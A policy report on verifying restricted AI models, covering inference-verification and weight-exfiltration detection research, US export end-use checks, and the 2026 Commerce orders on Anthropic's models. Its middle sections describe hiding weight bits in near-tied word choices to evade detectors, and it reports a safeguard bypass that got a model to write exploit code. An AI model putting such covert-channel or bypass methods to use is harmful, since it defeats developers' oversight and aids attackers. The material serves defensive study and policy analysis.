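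A trusted copy isn't always available, because developers keep their weights secret. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) had an auditor send requests that looked ordinary and then demand proof that the server had used the declared model. The method caught 42–99% of answers from a smaller substitute but only about 1–10% of answers from a lower-precision version. The researchers saw no false alarms in a few thousand honest test requests, so they had to extrapolate to estimate that the method would wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers.

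Even a low detection rate can be enough if the auditor checks often. If a server cheats on 10% of requests and the method catches 1% of the cheating, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the server. After 3,000 audits, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the prototype produced its proofs inside Intel TDX, one of the systems that TEE.fail broke. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the server's owner wanted to save money, whereas a partner that wants an unrestricted model may be willing to spend more.

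Verification can also detect an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in a server's ordinary answers. When a model could plausibly choose either of two words, the intruder's choice can encode one bit of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. It estimates that checking answers against a trusted copy would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

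Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token produces many false alarms on a busy service, so the results have to be combined over time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that the earlier detector, when set to sound an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. The paper's new method adds up weak evidence from many answers and is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the honest traffic doesn't change. It caught all the attacks by intruders without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

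An intruder who knows the seed can hide better by changing a word only when two choices are almost tied. On one of the four models, the new method failed to detect such a leak within 250 answers, even at the fastest leak rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At 250 million tokens a day, copying a terabyte that way would take almost 2,900 years. But a 32-byte encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length in the test. An intruder who already had the weights on a stolen disk, encrypted with that key, could then decrypt them.

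None of these methods can check a copy that the tester doesn't know about. A partner with readable weights could answer every test with the original model while running an altered version on another machine. The developer can rule this out only if the weights never become readable outside the approved environment. On a partner's premises, that depends on hardware whose makers don't promise to protect it from anyone with physical access to it.

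## Export controls and end-use checks

A developer can't prove from a distance that a partner has no hidden copy of a model or an exploit. Governments have the same problem with foreign buyers of weapons, machine tools and advanced chips, and they deal with it partly through end-use checks, which are on-site inspections of whether the recipient is keeping a controlled item where it promised to and using it as promised.

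The US Commerce, State and Defense departments each run end-use checks on physical goods, which are easier to find than a login or a file. In June 2026, Commerce also applied export law to AI models themselves.

### How the checks work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It makes pre-license checks before a shipment to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications afterward to find out what became of the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) sets out the process:

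1. A specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a check.
2. BIS tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, and arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. An officer goes to the place where the goods should be and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating. A supervisor makes the final decision.
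5. After a bad result, the specialist adds the company to an internal watch list, so that its later license applications get a closer look.

A favorable rating means the buyer is complying with its license. An unfavorable rating means there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to another user, and BIS should consider an investigation. An unverified rating means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or couldn't be found. BIS can then add the company to its public Unverified List of foreign buyers whose legitimacy it couldn't confirm. A company that stalls therefore risks being listed even if no officer ever sees a violation.

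The State Department's Blue Lantern program checks the foreign buyers of arms and other military items that private companies export. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers arms that the US government transfers itself. Golden Sentry's routine monitoring requires officials to observe at least one item or group of items in each recipient country every quarter, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). For more sensitive weapons, which get enhanced monitoring, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency requires officials to assess the security of the storage sites and count the weapons by serial number.

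### What the checks find

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a license decision, and the other 1,786 took place after a shipment. The report doesn't give the number of checks that found a problem.

The most recent ratings come from the Russia audit, which counted 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 38 of them unfavorable and 94 unverified, together about 20% of the total. In most of these cases the officer had failed to complete the check, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of a violation. BIS nonetheless cited the 20% as proof that its checks work.

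Blue Lantern closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and found 27% unfavorable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* put the previous year's share at more than a third. The most common cause in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, which rose to 55 cases from 32. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the buyer existed.

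Neither rate describes buyers in general, because officials choose whom to check. The State Department keeps a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications that may need a visit. Regional rates are also based on few checks. The unfavorable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50%, but the region accounted for 4% of the roughly 390 checks State began that year, so the 50% may represent about eight cases.

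### What auditors found

BIS checks a very small share of exports. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, it selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification out of more than 9.3 million, or about one in 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The comparison is somewhat unfair because, as BIS said in reply to the Russia audit, it has no authority over most US exports, and many others, such as farm products, don't need a security check. BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2022 and 2023.

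The failures after selection are harder to excuse. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the BIS case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. The other 76 had missed BIS's deadlines for closure, half of them by more than a year. Specialists had not added companies to the watch list after 13 bad results. BIS managers learned all this from the auditors, because the case system can't send a reminder when a check is overdue.

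The Russia audit found similar gaps. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed didn't know about or use the official guidelines for choosing shipments. When choosing, one looked back 12 months and another five years. The case system lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined closely. For seven checks, the specialists couldn't find any supporting documents, not even the officer's report of the visit. One company was added to the watch list nearly two years after its check closed, and 15 were never added.

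A developer with 200 partners wouldn't have the same coverage problem, since BIS completes about nine times that many checks a year. But the developer could easily repeat the other mistakes. An inspection achieves little if nobody reads the report, and a partner with a bad result may keep its access for months if nobody is responsible for acting on that result.

US military aid to Ukraine shows that record-keeping can fall far behind in an emergency and later improve substantially. About $1.7 billion of the equipment sent by mid-2023 required enhanced monitoring, but officials had not scanned and logged $1 billion of it within the required 90 days, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024). The Defense Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the overdue share had fallen from 60% to 12% by May 2024, even though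 the total had grown to $2.61 billion.

An overdue inventory means officials lacked a current record of a weapon, not that anybody had stolen it. Part of the improvement came from Ukraine reporting its own stocks. Self-reporting was probably the only quick way to count so many weapons during a war, but it depends on the recipient's honesty and care. The auditors noted discrepancies between Ukraine's inventories and the US database.

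In Israel, by contrast, tracking got worse. The Pentagon had records for 69% of the specially monitored weapons before the war in Gaza but only 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

Reports of possible violations can also go unresolved. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign governments might have broken the terms of US arms transfers, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). The State Department, which must investigate them, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO found that the department couldn't show it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting, and that it hadn't shared its findings with the US officials who work with the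 recipients and could prevent a repeat.

In the largest alleged diversion of AI chips, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security helped lead the investigation, but it doesn't say in its account whether an end-use check played any part. If the charges are true, bulky servers with serial numbers passed through companies set up to hide the real customer. A front company with access to a restricted model could pass that access on without shipping anything.

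A 2025 law should make BIS's results easier to judge. It requires yearly reports to congressional committees on end-use checks and license applications that involve companies on two of BIS's restricted lists, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

### The odds of visiting a violator

Suppose a developer has 200 partners, four of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 20 partners at random each year. The first violator escapes a visit if it is among the 180 partners that the inspectors skip, a chance of 180/200. If it does, 179 of the remaining 199 places are also safe for the second violator, and so on. The chance that all four escape is

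(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65,

so the inspectors have only about a 35% chance of reaching any violator. They must also recognize the violation when they get there. The last column of the table assumes that they do so half the time.

| Visits in a year | Chance of reaching at least one violator | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 35% | 19% |
| 40 at random | 59% | 34% |
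| 105 at random | 95% | 71% |
| 20 at random from a shortlist of 40 that includes three of the violators | 88% | 58% |

A good shortlist of partners to visit helps more than a bigger travel budget. Random visits to 20 partners a year would take five years to reach the same 88%, giving violators all that time to misuse the model. It therefore matters that BIS's specialists used such different methods to choose shipments. An AI developer could build its shortlist from unusual patterns in the logs it already reviews, though only for partners whose use it can see.

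Inspections can also produce false findings. If inspectors wrongly find fault with 5% of honest partners, 20 random visits a year produce on average about one false accusation and only 0.2 correct ones. The developer should therefore investigate a bad report more closely before expelling anyone.

Even for physical goods, BIS and its auditors disagree about how to decide how many visits are enough. The Russia audit recommended that BIS work out how many risky shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying that a fixed number would push its officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets. Both have a point. The table shows large gains from extra visits, but the figures in its last column depend just as much on how carefully inspectors look.

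### Inspecting something without a serial number

Enhanced monitoring of weapons combines security assessments of storage sites with inventories by serial number, and only the first suits a restricted model. An inspector can assess the security of the place where a partner stores exploits much as a Pentagon official assesses an armory. But an exploit can exist in any number of identical copies, and access isn't an object, so an inspector would have to compare records instead of counting serial numbers.

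| What an inspector could examine | What to compare it with | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved users | Current staff and their projects | A colleague borrowing someone's logged-in computer |
| Logs of the model's use | The developer's own record of requests | Anything done with the outputs afterward |
| Stored exploits | The requests that produced them and the dates for deletion | A copy on a private drive |
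| Subcontracts | The outside firms that actually handle findings | A finding passed on in conversation |

An inspector can detect the theft of a missile by counting the missiles left in the store. A similar check of Trenchant's files would not have revealed that Peter Williams had copied its exploits, because the originals stayed in place. Inspecting stored exploits is better at exposing neglect, such as files that the partner promised to delete but kept, or a former contractor who can still open them, though correcting that neglect wouldn't reveal an earlier theft.

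For a hosted model, a developer can check the user list and often the logs remotely, so a visit is mainly useful for the other two rows. Even there, advance notice gives a dishonest partner time to delete files or coach its staff. An unannounced visit would reveal more, but a bank would reasonably object to outsiders arriving without warning to read about its unpatched flaws, and each additional inspector increases the risk of a leak.

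If the partner holds the weights, an inspector could also count the machines meant to run the model and check who can enter the room. This is closer to an ordinary end-use check, though it would miss a copy hidden at another address.

Inspectors need some way to get companies to let them in. BIS can make future licenses harder to get for a company that refuses an inspection, and a developer could suspend that company's access to a hosted model. But the developers' published terms include no right of inspection, and no US agency appears to run end-use checks on the users of a restricted model.

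### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for something the general rules don't cover. This was the government's first use of export law on a dangerous AI model, and it involved no inspection of any partner.

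Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to another country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, as well as organizations formed abroad. The license requirement therefore applied to a French bank, a Canadian engineer at an American bank and some of Anthropic's own staff.

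Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic knew from vetting which organizations were using Mythos 5, but the order depended on each user's citizenship, which it could not reliably verify in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

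Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method revealed nothing unique to its strongest models. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though it says government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

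The bypass was a weak reason to cut off Mythos 5, whoever was right about Fable 5. Partners using Mythos 5 had no need to get past Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic had already given them a version with fewer safeguards. The government could still have worried that foreign intelligence services would gain access to Mythos 5 through a partner, but the Amazon report wasn't evidence of that.

The shutdown also did not cover an older model with similar skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early members of Project Glasswing, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

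### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A source told Reuters that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest US corporations (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

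Commerce's second letter solved the problem that had forced the shutdown, which was that Anthropic can tell which organization an account belongs to but can't easily tell the user's nationality. The letter exempted listed partners' foreign staff, leaving each partner responsible for its own employees, as Anthropic's program already did.

Four days later, on June 30, Commerce withdrew the controls altogether. Lutnick wrote on X that "a license is no longer required" for either model, citing a BIS evaluation of the remaining risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal the same day and restored Fable 5 on July 1.

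In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Although the legal requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would regain Mythos 5, so the government kept some influence over who got the model.

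That influence extends to other developers. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The president's June executive order includes a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee after OpenAI's limited release that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow this process, S&P Global (2026) reported.

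### Whether remote access is an export

An export normally crosses a border, but US law also recognizes deemed exports, which take place inside the country. If a company in New York gives controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Canada because the engineer could take the knowledge out of the country.

The rule applies only if the company has "released" the technology, and Commerce's case is weakest on this point. A user of a hosted model never sees its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules and explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009,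 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. This suggests that lawmakers think BIS lacks that authority now, although Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

Commerce could argue that access lets a foreign laboratory distill the model, which may be nearly as good as receiving it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but exempts object code, which machines run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated more strictly.

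That is a good legal argument, but it doesn't remove the security problem. A foreign intelligence service that wants an exploit doesn't have to copy the model, because a few hours of access may be enough. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a mismatch between export law, which controls the transfer of things, and this case, in which the use of a capability crosses the border.

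The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, which is to count a model's individual answers as technology if they contain information necessary to develop controlled items. The developer would clearly have released those answers. But Lutnick restricted the models in his letter, not particular answers, and he didn't specify which controlled items the answers might help someone develop.

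The order had other legal weaknesses. It relied on two provisions. One concerns military intelligence users in a specific group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology. In a June 18 letter, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that this provision requires (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one for this kind of order.

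An exception for software that is already widely available might have protected Fable 5, which was on general sale. It would have been less useful for Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use.

The argument for applying export controls is much stronger when a partner holds the weights. Sending them to a foreign data center moves the technology itself, and letting a foreign engineer in the US read them probably counts as releasing it. The rules are still unsettled, though. A January 2025 regulation would have required licenses for the weights of some advanced models, but that May BIS said it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

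A court may never settle the question of remote access. Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into its legal software, sued the government on June 23. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that the company had lost access to the model and employs developers who work from Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction. No ruling appears to be public. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court could decide that there is nothing left to rule on.

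### The cost to defenders

iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that security leaders called on the government to lift the controls, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. The order stopped vetted partners from using Mythos 5 on their own systems, but it did not stop attackers who already had an exploit or used another model. If Anthropic's tests were right, those attackers could also have found the flaws described in the Amazon report without Fable 5.

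The government had a case for acting quickly. On June 12 it couldn't be sure how far the bypass went, and an attacker could have done a lot of damage while officials investigated. A short suspension of Fable 5, which anyone could buy, was a defensible precaution. But for Mythos 5, an exemption for vetted partners and their staff was workable, as Commerce showed two weeks later. Including it in the first letter would have kept many defenders connected.

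Foreign defenders had the least protection. The June 26 exemption restored access for US organizations, so a European power company had to wait longer than an American one, regardless of its security. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warned that the cutoff had shown allies how suddenly they could lose a model, and that other countries might rely more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. No developer or government can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.
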